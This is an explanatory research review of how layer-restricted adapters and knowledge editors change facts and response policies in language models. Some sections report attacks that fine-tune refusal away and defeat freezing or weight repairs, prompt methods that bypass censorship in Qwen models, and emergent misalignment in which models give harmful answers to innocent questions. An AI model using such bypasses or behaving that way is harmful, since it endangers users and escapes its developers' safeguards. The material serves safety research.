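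The late adapters' higher boundedness is not clearly an advantage either, because these adapters taught the model fewer facts to over-apply. A rough estimate can adjust for this by assuming that acquisition is the share of facts learned, and that the model treats the other facts as it did before training, when it got 99.3% of the negative controls right. The full-stack score of 33.3% then implies a score of about 26% on the learned facts. A late adapter that also scored 26% on its learned facts would score about 61% overall, and the actual score is 57.1%. By this estimate, late training does not make learned facts any better bounded. Early and middle adapters score far below the 75% and 71% that the same estimate predicts, so they seem to have disturbed the model's answers to these questions without teaching it the facts.

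### Why fact editors choose earlier layers

ROME and MEMIT work well in layers where the localised adapters did worst. By default, *EasyEdit* (2023), a software library for knowledge editing, applies ROME to layer 5 and MEMIT to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers. These layers are in or next to the lowest quarter of the model, though people often call this mid-layer editing.

The recall route might explain how both results can be true. In grafting experiments by Nief and colleagues, recall in Gemma and Llama depended largely on the last quarter of the layers, roughly the layers a late adapter can change. Training all the layers may work better because it can also use enrichment, which ROME relies on instead of recall.

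It is still unclear why an early adapter can't enrich the subject as ROME does. One possible reason is that ROME inserts a vector already optimised to produce the answer, whereas an adapter has to learn something similar through ordinary training on eight examples, while also learning 24 other facts. This is a conjecture, because Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test which token positions their adapters act through. They also say that experiments with other training methods would be needed to separate properties of the model from properties of LoRA.

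Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, changed 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the original weights in one place at a time. They tried five choices of component in each of the 32 layers, and almost all of these 160 locations gave nearly perfect accuracy on the trained questions. Accuracy on paraphrases depended more on depth. In LLaMA and two other models, it peaked at about layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, and had a smaller peak at about layers 20 to 25. With enough training, then, early layers can learn facts, and training them gives the best accuracy on reworded questions.

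The choice of LoRA does not explain the whole disagreement. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) put adapters in either the first 16 or the last 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the same model Ramnauth and Scassellati used. They taught the model false statements from CounterFact or invented telephone numbers, in amounts from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. On CounterFact, adapters in the first half generally stored the changes better, and those in the second half reached their limit sooner as the amount grew. Adapters in the first half occasionally did better than adapters in every layer. On the telephone numbers, the two halves sometimes performed similarly. Adapters on MLPs alone consistently did better than adapters on attention alone, which agrees with the use of MLPs in ROME.

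The size of the windows may explain some of this. The first half of the model reaches the middle layers, whereas Ramnauth and Scassellati's early window covers only eight layers. The tests also differ. A CounterFact edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one, which is easier than producing the right answer. Back and colleagues tested how well the model had memorised its training items, not whether the knowledge transferred. They add that adapters restricted to some layers were more sensitive to training settings and sometimes failed to train.

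Ramnauth and Scassellati found that late adapters transferred facts better than early ones in Llama, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The gap ranged from 7.8 points in Gemma to 63.3 in OLMo. However, this advantage seems specific to a kind of training in which a narrow adapter learns each fact from a handful of examples.

### Policies: an action and a gate?

| Adapter | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness | "No policy" label given when a policy applied |
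|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stack | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Early | 84.1% | 88.2% | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Middle | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% | 9.3% |
| Late | 93.1% | 87.6% | 64.2% | 4.2% |

Unlike the facts, most of the policies could be learned by training any one of the three windows. The policies also needed far fewer examples. With one example each, training the full stack reached 83.2% acquisition for policies and 2.4% for facts. This is probably because the model could already tell whether an email request names a recipient and only had to connect that with a response, whereas nothing in pretraining connects Norvessa with Lumo.

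Ramnauth and Scassellati focus on the smaller difference between the middle and late windows. Late adapters scored 5.1 points higher on acquisition, while middle adapters scored 21.6 points higher on boundedness. They conclude that acquisition and boundedness are partly separable components of learning a policy. In the email example, a late adapter would be better at teaching the model to ask for a recipient, and a middle adapter would be better at teaching it not to ask when the user has named Maya.

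The claim is better supported for boundedness than for acquisition. Over the three runs, the advantage on boundedness ranged from 15.3 to 26.7 points, and the advantage on acquisition from 0.8 to 10.4.

### Do late adapters learn the action better?

A model can fail an acquisition prompt in two ways. It can give the "no policy" label, which means that it withheld an action it should have taken, or it can give some other wrong answer, such as asking for the wrong detail. Only the second kind of mistake suggests that it has not learned the action. Ramnauth and Scassellati counted the first kind to make sure that high boundedness did not come from a model that simply withheld everything. Combined with the accuracy scores, their counts also give the number of mistakes of the second kind:

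| Adapter | Acquisition, 750 answers: wrongly withheld | Acquisition: other mistakes | Transfer, 450 answers: wrongly withheld | Transfer: other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stack | 26 | 19 | 22 | 4 |
| Early | 63 | 56 | 18 | 35 |
| Middle | 78 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Late | 31 | 21 | 19 | 37 |

With middle adapters, the model made 90 mistakes on acquisition prompts, 78 of them by wrongly withholding the action. When it acted, it chose the right action in 660 of 672 cases (98%), compared with 698 of 719 (97%) with late adapters. The late adapters therefore lead on acquisition only because the model acts more often with them, which is no evidence that late layers are a better place to learn which action to take.

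The transfer prompts show the opposite pattern. On these, the model made 37 other mistakes with late adapters and 9 with middle ones. The counts were 41 and 6 in one capacity control and 40 and 9 in the other, so this is one of the steadier patterns in the data. Late adapters seem to be worse than middle ones at teaching the action in new cases. In familiar cases, the early window looks weakest, with 56 other mistakes on acquisition.

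### Do middle adapters learn the gate better?

Boundedness also depends on how readily a model acts. A model that uses the "no policy" label more often will get more negative controls right, but it will also withhold more often when it should act. Middle-layer adapters showed both effects. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that localised adapters can differ in how conservatively they apply a policy, but they don't correct the boundedness scores for this.

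The capacity controls provide two more sets of results for each window. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from the main experiment, the second from the rank-32 control, and the third from the other control, which for localised adapters repeats the main set-up at rank 8.

| Adapter | Correctly withheld | Wrongly withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73.1% / 83.1% / 86.0% | 6.8% / 13.3% / 11.3% | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.3 |
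| Middle | 85.8% / 88.7% / 93.1% | 9.3% / 8.2% / 7.4% | 2.4 / 2.6 / 2.9 |
| Late | 64.2% / 64.9% / 68.2% | 4.2% / 5.3% / 3.4% | 2.1 / 2.0 / 2.3 |

In the main experiment, middle adapters withheld much better than early ones, but the early score had a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. In the controls, the lead shrank to 5–7 points. Late adapters were far behind in all three sets. Their poor withholding is therefore the firmer finding, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the middle layers have a special role.

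Early adapters achieved some of their boundedness by withholding too much, however. The last column corrects for this with d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, whatever their readiness to give one answer or the other:

d′ = z(share correctly withheld) − z(share wrongly withheld)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that gave the "no policy" label at random would have a d′ of 0, no matter how often it used the label. The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are only a rough guide because they pool 25 different policies.

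Measured by d′, early and late adapters were about equally good at detecting when a policy applied, and the model was just more cautious with early ones. Middle adapters were better than both in all three sets, though not as good as the full stack, whose d′ was about 3.0 each time. The middle layers may be a somewhat better place to learn when a policy applies. But the middle adapters' d′ was only 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the late adapters', and part of the 21.6-point difference in boundedness comes from a difference in caution.

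### Withholding with very few examples

Ramnauth and Scassellati also cite the order in which the model seems to learn as evidence for a separate gate. Full-stack adapters reached 83.2% acquisition with one training example per policy and 96.0% with two, but boundedness was 0% in both cases. Boundedness rose to 68.0% with four examples, 77.3% with eight and 94.7% with twelve. They interpret this to mean that the model first learns to act, over-applying the policy, and later learns to withhold the action.

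But the untrained model scored 0% on the same negative controls, and it can hardly have been over-applying the policies, since it gave the right action on only 4% of the direct prompts and none of the paraphrases. It probably failed because the negative controls require a particular label that it had not been trained to use. On the negative controls for facts, where the right answer may be an ordinary "no", it scored 99.3%.

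The model therefore has to learn the "no policy" label to score above zero on policies, presumably from training examples that contain it. Ramnauth and Scassellati do not report how many training examples are withholding cases or at which budget they first appear. If the first two examples of every policy are cases where it applies, 0% was the only possible score, and it is not evidence of the order in which a model learns the two things when it sees both from the start.

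The causal rules make this more likely. Their negative controls also need a special label, and boundedness was 0% with zero, one or two training examples, then 66.7% with four. Two unrelated lessons would be unlikely to rise from zero to about two-thirds at the same number of examples unless their training sets changed in the same way at that point. Procedures show a similar jump, from 1.3% with two examples to 100% with four, but they are harder to interpret because the untrained model already scored 100%.

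This objection affects only the argument from timing. In the comparison between windows, every adapter learned the policies from the same ten examples each.

### Do other models and other policies show the same split?

Training adapters in the middle layers produced better withholding than training them in the late layers in all five models, by 10.0 points in Gemma, 11.8 in Qwen, 16.4 in OLMo, 23.3 in Llama and 25.1 in Mistral. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of all five results going in the predicted direction would be ½⁵, or about 3%. However, the researchers had already found the pattern in Llama. For the four new models alone, the probability is ½⁴, or about 6%.

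The replication table covers only the withholding half of the claim. It does not compare late and middle adapters on acquisition, where the case for a split is weakest, or early and middle adapters on boundedness. The researchers used the budgets they had chosen for Llama in every model, and they warn that these may be too small for some. They claim only that the direction of the differences is robust, because much else about the profiles varied with the model family.

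*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides independent evidence from refusal training. The study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers, to refuse harmful requests, using rank-1 adapters on one MLP matrix per layer in layers 5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40. Training layers 17 to 32 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning ability. It matched training adapters in all 48 layers on two reasoning benchmarks and scored slightly lower on two others.

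This supports training a policy in the middle layers, but it is weak evidence about the gate. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, so the model saw no examples of when to answer. The trade-off is between safety and performance in mathematics, science and programming, and a model can do well on both while still refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. The middle and late bands also overlap at layers 25 to 32.

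It is not obvious why late adapters should be worse at detecting when a policy applies. If the frozen layers have already encoded that the user mentioned Maya, that information is still in the residual stream, and a late adapter could learn to use it. But a late adapter cannot change what the earlier layers compute, so training only the last layers may not be enough if the model needs to represent the request differently to separate the two cases reliably.

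*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports a limit of this kind in looped models, which pass text through the same stack of layers several times. In Ouro-1.4B, an adapter at layer 20, after the middle layers, learned the format of the answers. But when it was active only in the last of four passes, the model got through 2.6 lines of the task, compared with 2.5 without an adapter and 21.6 with one at layer 6. When the layer 20 adapter was active in every pass, the middle layers could process its output in the next pass, and the model got through at least 24 lines. The task did not involve withholding a response, so the parallel is loose, but the result shows that a late adapter can learn the form of an answer without the computation needed to get it right.

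## What else changes when only some layers are trained?

Training only a few layers can still change a model's other behaviour, even though the weights in the remaining layers stay the same. A model that learns that Norvessa's capital is Lumo should still reject similar false claims, such as that the capital is Merin. It should also keep its unrelated knowledge and skills, such as arithmetic, and its safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

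A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and few studies run all of them. Ramnauth and Scassellati score boundedness only on near misses, and leave to future work unrelated abilities, safety, and the question of whether localised training reduces unwanted changes or just moves them elsewhere. The evidence on those points comes from studies that used other methods, and it gives little reason to expect that changing only a few layers will limit the effects.

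### Other facts about the same subject

Meng and colleagues tested whether ROME also changes facts about neighbouring subjects. *Relation Also Knows*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, looked at other facts about the edited subject. In its example, ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus from German to British, and the model then also gives British answers about his wife and his club.

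They counted another fact as preserved if its true object was still more probable than the newly inserted one. The unedited models score 100% on this test by construction. Liu and colleagues compared ROME with their own method, which edits a later layer at a different token:

| Model and edit | New fact holds when reworded | Same relation, other subjects preserved | Same subject, other relations preserved |
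|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, later edit | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J, later edit | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, later edit | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

In both GPT models, the new object inserted by ROME became more likely than the true answer to an unrelated question more than half the time. This happens because ROME makes its edit at the end of the subject's name, where the MLP's input does not yet include the relation that follows.

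The later edit acts at the last token of the relation, such as the final "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of", in a layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way up the model. The residual stream there contains information about both the person and the question, but the edit risks changing everyone's citizenship. Without a constraint to protect other subjects, only 35.1% of the facts about them stayed intact in GPT-2 XL. Even with the constraint, the new fact held less often when the prompt was reworded, and the two GPT models wrote less fluent text. Moving the edit mostly changed which closely related facts it damaged. Because the layer and the token changed together, the comparison doesn't show the effect of depth alone.

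These figures come from single edits. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite several 2024 papers reporting that repeated or large-scale editing can degrade earlier edits, weaken safety behaviour or make the model collapse.

### Unrelated knowledge and skills

LoRA is often said to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. Experiments in *LoKI*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues, suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of low-rank adapter. The paper measures forgetting as the average percentage drop in scores on six general benchmarks, including tests of world knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense.

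In one experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to rate a text's relevance to a query from 1 to 7. Full fine-tuning lowered its general scores by 84%. Among three variants of LoRA, DoRA lowered them by 12%, PiSSA by 49%, and CorDA by 84%. CorDA matched the drop from full fine-tuning even though its changes were low-rank.

Some of this damage is probably a change in how the model responds rather than lost knowledge. After full fine-tuning, and after CorDA, the model scored exactly zero on two multiple-choice tests where guessing would have earned some marks. It had learned to reply with a relevance score, so it may have stopped answering in the required form. If so, a response policy spread to prompts where it doesn't belong, which lowers a benchmark average just as forgotten facts would.

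Wang and colleagues propose a method, LoKI, that trains only the weights that contribute least to what the model can already do. It works on the second matrix of each MLP, one row at a time, where each row sets one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To estimate how much a row contributes to an answer, LoKI scales the row's contribution z from near zero to full strength in m = 7 steps and averages the gradient of the answer's score S:

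attribution ≈ (1/m) × Σ ∂S(kz/m)/∂z, for k = 1 to m

The questions come from the MMLU knowledge test. For each question, LoKI picks the rows with the lowest attribution in each layer, up to a quota that is the same for every layer. It then trains the rows it picked most often and freezes everything else. With a 10% quota, it trains about 409 of the 4,096 rows in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

The main test taught the instruction-tuned version of that model to write calls to software tools:

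| Method | Trainable weights | Accuracy on tool calls | Average loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 42 million | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows, with low-rank updates | 16 million | 57.2% | 1.3% |

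LoKI with 30% of the rows trained more than 13 times as many weights as LoRA and forgot far less, so the number of trainable weights predicts side effects poorly. The comparison with LoRA is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues used a LoRA model that the dataset's creators had already trained. DoRA, which they ran at the same rank, is a fairer comparison, and LoKI still did better. Most of the drop in LoRA's average score came from two tests of common sense. Its score on TriviaQA, the closest of the six to a test of stored facts, fell only from 65.8% to 64.6%.

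In the small Qwen model, with 10% of the rows trainable, general scores fell by 8.9% with the equal quota and by 30.5% when the researchers instead chose the lowest-scoring rows in the whole model. This may be evidence against concentrating training in a few layers, but dropping the quota may instead have concentrated the changes around the rows that matter most, because Wang and colleagues also found that the most and least important rows tend to be in the same layers. Even the least important rows affect general scores, which fell by 11% when 1% of these rows were set to zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

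In a single-layer comparison by Zhang, Xie and Zhang, adapters in higher layers harmed general question answering slightly less than adapters in the lowest layers. This is the closest result to a direct test, which would train the same amount in each band of layers and then run the general benchmarks. Neither study measured safety.

### Freezing the layers that matter for refusal

To protect safety behaviour, researchers have instead chosen which layers to freeze. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for these layers by measuring, at each layer, the angle between the last-token vectors of two harmless requests and the angle between those of a harmless and a harmful request. The two angles were about the same in the first layers. In the middle layers, the angle between harmless and harmful requests became clearly larger, and the gap then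 levelled off.

This gave a rough range. Li and colleagues refined it by multiplying the weights of different bands of layers by a constant and counting how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused. Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused 169. When they multiplied the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15, it refused 297, more than with any neighbouring range, so they called these the model's safety layers. The method therefore defines safety layers partly by their effect on over-refusal.

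They then fine-tuned four models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content, once with all layers trainable and once with the safety layers frozen. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model was willing to answer:

| Model | Frozen layers | Before fine-tuning | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
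| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

Freezing a few middle layers, called the safety layers, prevented most of the damage to safety and barely reduced performance on the new task. General knowledge also changed little, with Llama-3 scoring 65.4% on MMLU when these layers were frozen and 64.9% when they weren't. But the unfrozen version answered over four times as many harmful requests, a change that a test of unrelated knowledge alone would have missed.

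Freezing the safety layers gave weaker protection when the training data included harmful examples. With 50 of them added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2 answered 26.0% of harmful requests after full training and 7.9% with the safety layers frozen. With 200 added, the figures were 93.5% and 68.3%. Phi-3-mini answered 78.8% even with the layers frozen.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing layers as a defence against someone who deliberately trains the rest to comply. They first removed refusal from six models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful examples. Then, while a damaged model wrote its answer, they replaced its whole residual stream at one layer with that of the original model. This had little effect below a certain depth, above which refusal returned quite suddenly. That result suggested freezing every layer up to this depth and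 repeating the attack.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers. The restricted attack cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 92–96% to 0–1%. Refusal also fell almost to zero in the other five models. In Llama, the depth at which the original model's activations could restore refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Some of this shift was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models and swapping their activations changes nothing. But the attack didn't need to change the layers where refusal had seemed recoverable.

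Lee and colleagues also froze the exact bands of layers that Li and colleagues had published, in the same four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar refusal rates. Li and colleagues had found that freezing other layers did not protect their models, so whether freezing the safety layers works better than freezing others seems to depend on what the training data contain.

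Freezing layers helps preserve refusal when few of the training examples are harmful. With the first 18 layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples, but not after twenty-five. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore use freezing to protect against harmful examples included by accident, but not against a customer who chooses the data.

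Counting refusals also misses part of what freezing did, because the models kept some of their caution even when they stopped refusing. Across the six models, the share of answers that were not refusals but that a separate safety classifier still rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. About two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

The two studies also disagree about what safety training adds. Li and colleagues found no gap between the angles in models without safety training, and concluded that these models can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on three such models, and the probes scored a harmful request above a harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% in the safety-trained versions. A probe can find a difference along one direction that is too small to affect the overall angle. The gap in the middle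 layers may therefore show where harmfulness starts to have a large effect on the residual stream, even though the information was available before safety training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The side effects described so far were somewhat predictable from the training data, since a model trained to comply with some harmful requests will probably comply with others. Emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects, is harder to anticipate. Betley and colleagues first showed this with models trained to write insecure code. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and showed that low-rank adapters could produce it.

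Training a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to make a model give misaligned answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the work by Turner and colleagues. They trained one such adapter in Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and froze the rest of the model. They then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply during training.

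The adapter made the model give harmful answers to innocent questions, but it showed no strong effect on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore change one kind of safety behaviour while leaving another mostly intact, and this model would have passed a test of refusal alone.

Rao and colleagues are sceptical about how robust the phenomenon is. At first, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Their results cast more doubt on claims about how easily the effect can be reversed than on its existence.

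### How a confined change spreads

A rank-1 adapter is simple enough to show how such a small change can have broad effects. In the minimal version from Turner and colleagues, it sits on the second matrix of an MLP. At rank 1, the LoRA matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If k is the pattern of detector activations, the adapter adds

α(a · k)b

to the residual stream. It can only ever add multiples of one vector, b. The prompt affects how much of b it adds.

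The effect can spread if a · k is large on prompts unrelated to finance. A dataset of only bad financial advice has no examples from other subjects where the model should answer normally, so training doesn't directly discourage this. In terms of the email rule, the model is trained on the action without any examples that would teach it the gate.

The effect also grows through the later layers. Let F_l(x) be what layer l adds to a residual stream x, and let δ_l be the difference that the adapter has made to the stream by the time it reaches that layer. Leaving out other token positions,

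δ_{l+1} = δ_l + F_l(x_l + δ_l) − F_l(x_l)

The weights inside F_l are the same in both terms, and only the input differs. But a layer that responds to the direction b will now add something different, and the layers above it will respond to that change. Attention heads can also carry the difference to later tokens. If the later layers already respond to some direction after pretraining as a sign of, say, a careless or malicious author, an adapter that writes along that direction can change answers on many subjects at once.

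This is only one explanation, but it fits what Soligo and colleagues found in 2025. Their separately fine-tuned models developed similar directions associated with misalignment, and the researchers could use a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a way of preventing emergent misalignment by penalising selected internal features at layer 20 during fine-tuning. With prolonged training, the misalignment came back, even when the researchers trained only the layers up to 20 and froze everything above. The upper layers still had their original weights, so they must have been responding to a changed input. In another test, the researchers left the later layers of a misaligned model as they were and replaced only the activations of the generated tokens at layer 20. The misalignment disappeared, with no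 loss in the quality of the text. This doesn't identify which lower layer is responsible, but it shows that the later layers were not enough to cause the misalignment by themselves.

A smaller update also doesn't necessarily have narrower effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), low-rank adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same code did not. The rank-1 adapter moved activations slightly towards a direction associated with misalignment (cosine 0.17), and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (cosine −0.10). One possible reason is that an adapter with so little capacity has to rely on a general direction the model already uses, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the narrow task in more specific ways. This is one model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning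 is generally safer.

### Repairing a model in a different place

If later layers spread the effect of a change, one should be able to stop that effect somewhere other than where training made the change. Lee and colleagues tried this with the weights by splitting each update into rank-one parts and removing the two largest. This restored refusal in four models after short harmful training that changed only attention. But in Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective, and an attacker could defeat it by spreading the update over more directions.

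An informal experiment in 2026 tried a repair with activations instead. It used a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter that made it give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran this copy and the original model on the same questions, and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in the copy with those from the original. The heads were all in layers 12 to 19 of 28. A language model judged the answers to 36 new medical questions:

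| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Accuracy on a set of easy science questions did not fall. The size of the adapter's change to a component did not predict how much that component affected the answers (rank correlation −0.17).

The adapter may have changed attention weights, although the description of the experiment puts it in an MLP. The search tested only the 200 components that the adapter had changed most, out of 784 heads and 224 pieces of MLPs. If only MLP weights had changed, those 200 should all have been pieces of MLPs, and the search could not have ended with 17 heads. If the adapter did change attention, it is less surprising that the bad advice depended on these heads. If it didn't, the advice depended on heads whose own weights had never changed,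 which could happen if they were reading a residual stream that the adapter had altered.

The questions were also medical, like the training data, so the experiment shows that the repair removes the trained behaviour, but not that it removes broader misalignment. The repair doesn't change any weights, so it requires running both models at once.

The experimenter also tried to produce the bad advice in the original model by adding a single vector, the average difference between the two models' activations at layer 15. On 15 questions, the number of safe answers fell from 14 to 9, but a random vector of the same size lowered it to 12. Only two answers became clearly unsafe, compared with one for the random vector. This counts somewhat against the simplest account, that one direction in the residual stream is enough to cause the behaviour. But the test used too few questions to be conclusive,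 and the average difference at one layer may not match the vector an adapter learns to write.

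## Can a fact and a policy be edited separately?

Showing that facts and policies can be edited separately requires changing each without disturbing the other, then making both changes in the same model. The existing evidence is partial, but it suggests that training can change a policy a great deal while the model keeps its facts. There is less evidence on whether editing a fact leaves policies intact, because researchers who edit facts mostly test the effect on other facts. When separate editing does work, the reason doesn't seem to be that facts and policies sit at different depths.

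### A two-way test

Suppose a model has learned both running examples, so it gives Lumo as the capital of Norvessa and asks for a recipient when an email request doesn't name one. One edit changes the capital to Merin. The other changes the rule, so the model writes the email immediately and leaves a blank for the missing name. A researcher makes four versions of the model: one with neither edit, two with one edit each, and one with both.

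Each version answers questions about the capital and handles a set of email requests, half of which name a recipient. An answer is correct if it matches what the edits in that version should produce, so "Lumo" is correct before the fact edit and "Merin" after it. All the numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, then the percentage of email requests handled correctly.

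| Edits in the model | Full separation | Partial: one direction only | Partial: fails in combination | Failed separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97 / 95 | 97 / 95 | 97 / 95 | 97 / 95 |
| Fact | 96 / 95 | 96 / 94 | 96 / 95 | 95 / 51 |
| Policy | 97 / 94 | 62 / 95 | 96 / 94 | 48 / 93 |
| Both | 96 / 94 | 60 / 94 | 61 / 93 | 50 / 47 |

In the second column, the fact edit leaves the policy intact, but the policy edit lowers the fact score by 35 points. In the third, each edit seems to have no side effects on its own, and problems appear only when both are applied. In the last column, the fact edit cuts the policy score to 51% because the model now responds to every request with a question about the recipient, which is correct for only half of them. A researcher who tested only requests without a recipient would have concluded that the policy was intact.

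Accuracy can also hide interference that a continuous score reveals. Let S be log P("Merin") − log P("Lumo") after a question about the capital. Then

interaction = S(both) − S(fact) − S(policy) + S(neither)

should be close to zero if the policy edit leaves the effect of the fact edit alone. Take invented values of −4 with neither edit, 5 with the fact edit, −4 with the policy edit and 1 with both. The interaction is 1 − 5 + 4 − 4 = −4. The model still prefers Merin, so its accuracy looks perfect, but the policy edit has cancelled 4 of the 9 points that the fact edit gained.

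The last step is to remove each edit in turn from the model that has both. Removing the fact edit should restore the old capital and keep the new rule, and removing the policy edit should restore the old behaviour and keep the new capital. This step is informative if the researcher trained the second edit with the first in place, because the second may have come to depend on the first. If the researcher trained the two edits separately on the same starting model and then added them together, the step is trivial, because subtracting one gives a version that already exists.

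Training a model on almost anything can shift its other behaviour a little, so the researcher should check whether the policy edit harms the fact more than an unrelated edit of the same size in the same layers. To test whether depth matters, the researcher could make the two edits in the same band of layers and then in different bands. If facts and policies are separated by depth, the edits should interfere less when they are in different bands.

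Ramnauth and Scassellati had most of what this test requires, including fact and policy adapters at several depths. But they trained each kind of lesson separately, so a fact and a policy could not interfere with each other. They list interference between objectives, and the removal or reversal of adapters, as future work. They also suggest giving a model several adapters in different regions, each with its own role. This would be useful only if the adapters passed something like the two-way test.

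Some policies refer to facts, which complicates scoring. Suppose the model has a rule to answer questions about Norvessa's capital in French. After the capital is changed from Lumo to Merin, the model should answer questions about Merin in French and stop doing so for Lumo. A model whose responses stayed the same would have failed to follow the rule. The test therefore has to score whether the rule still holds, rather than whether every response is unchanged.

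### Censored models that keep the facts

The best evidence that a policy can change while the facts remain comes from models trained to avoid certain subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs.

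The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the final test. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately, supplied more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used another model to record whether each answer mentioned a fact, contradicted it or left it out. They counted a fact as revealed if more of the ten answers mentioned it correctly than contradicted it.

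By this measure, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning for honesty and 73% after. The training examples showed a model staying honest despite instructions to deceive, or admitting that it had deceived someone. They contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model's weights.

The training may not have worked by making the model more honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the model's answers more truthful, though by a smaller amount. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model's answers less truthful. Some of the gain may come from fine-tuning weakening the censorship, whatever the examples are about.

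Casademunt and colleagues could also bypass the policy without changing any weights. One method put 16 earlier questions and truthful answers in the prompt, and even unrelated chat answers helped. Another dropped the chat format and asked the model to continue a document in which a censored AI evades a question and an unbiased one answers it. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Since only the prompt changed, these results show that the policy depends on cues in the prompt that the facts do not depend on.

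Casademunt and colleagues provide some evidence that censorship training did not teach the models to treat false claims as facts. When shown their own false answers as if another model had written them, the censored models identified the falsehoods nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Models that had learned the falsehoods as facts should have accepted them. However, the result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers instead asked directly whether the last response contained anything inaccurate, the smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

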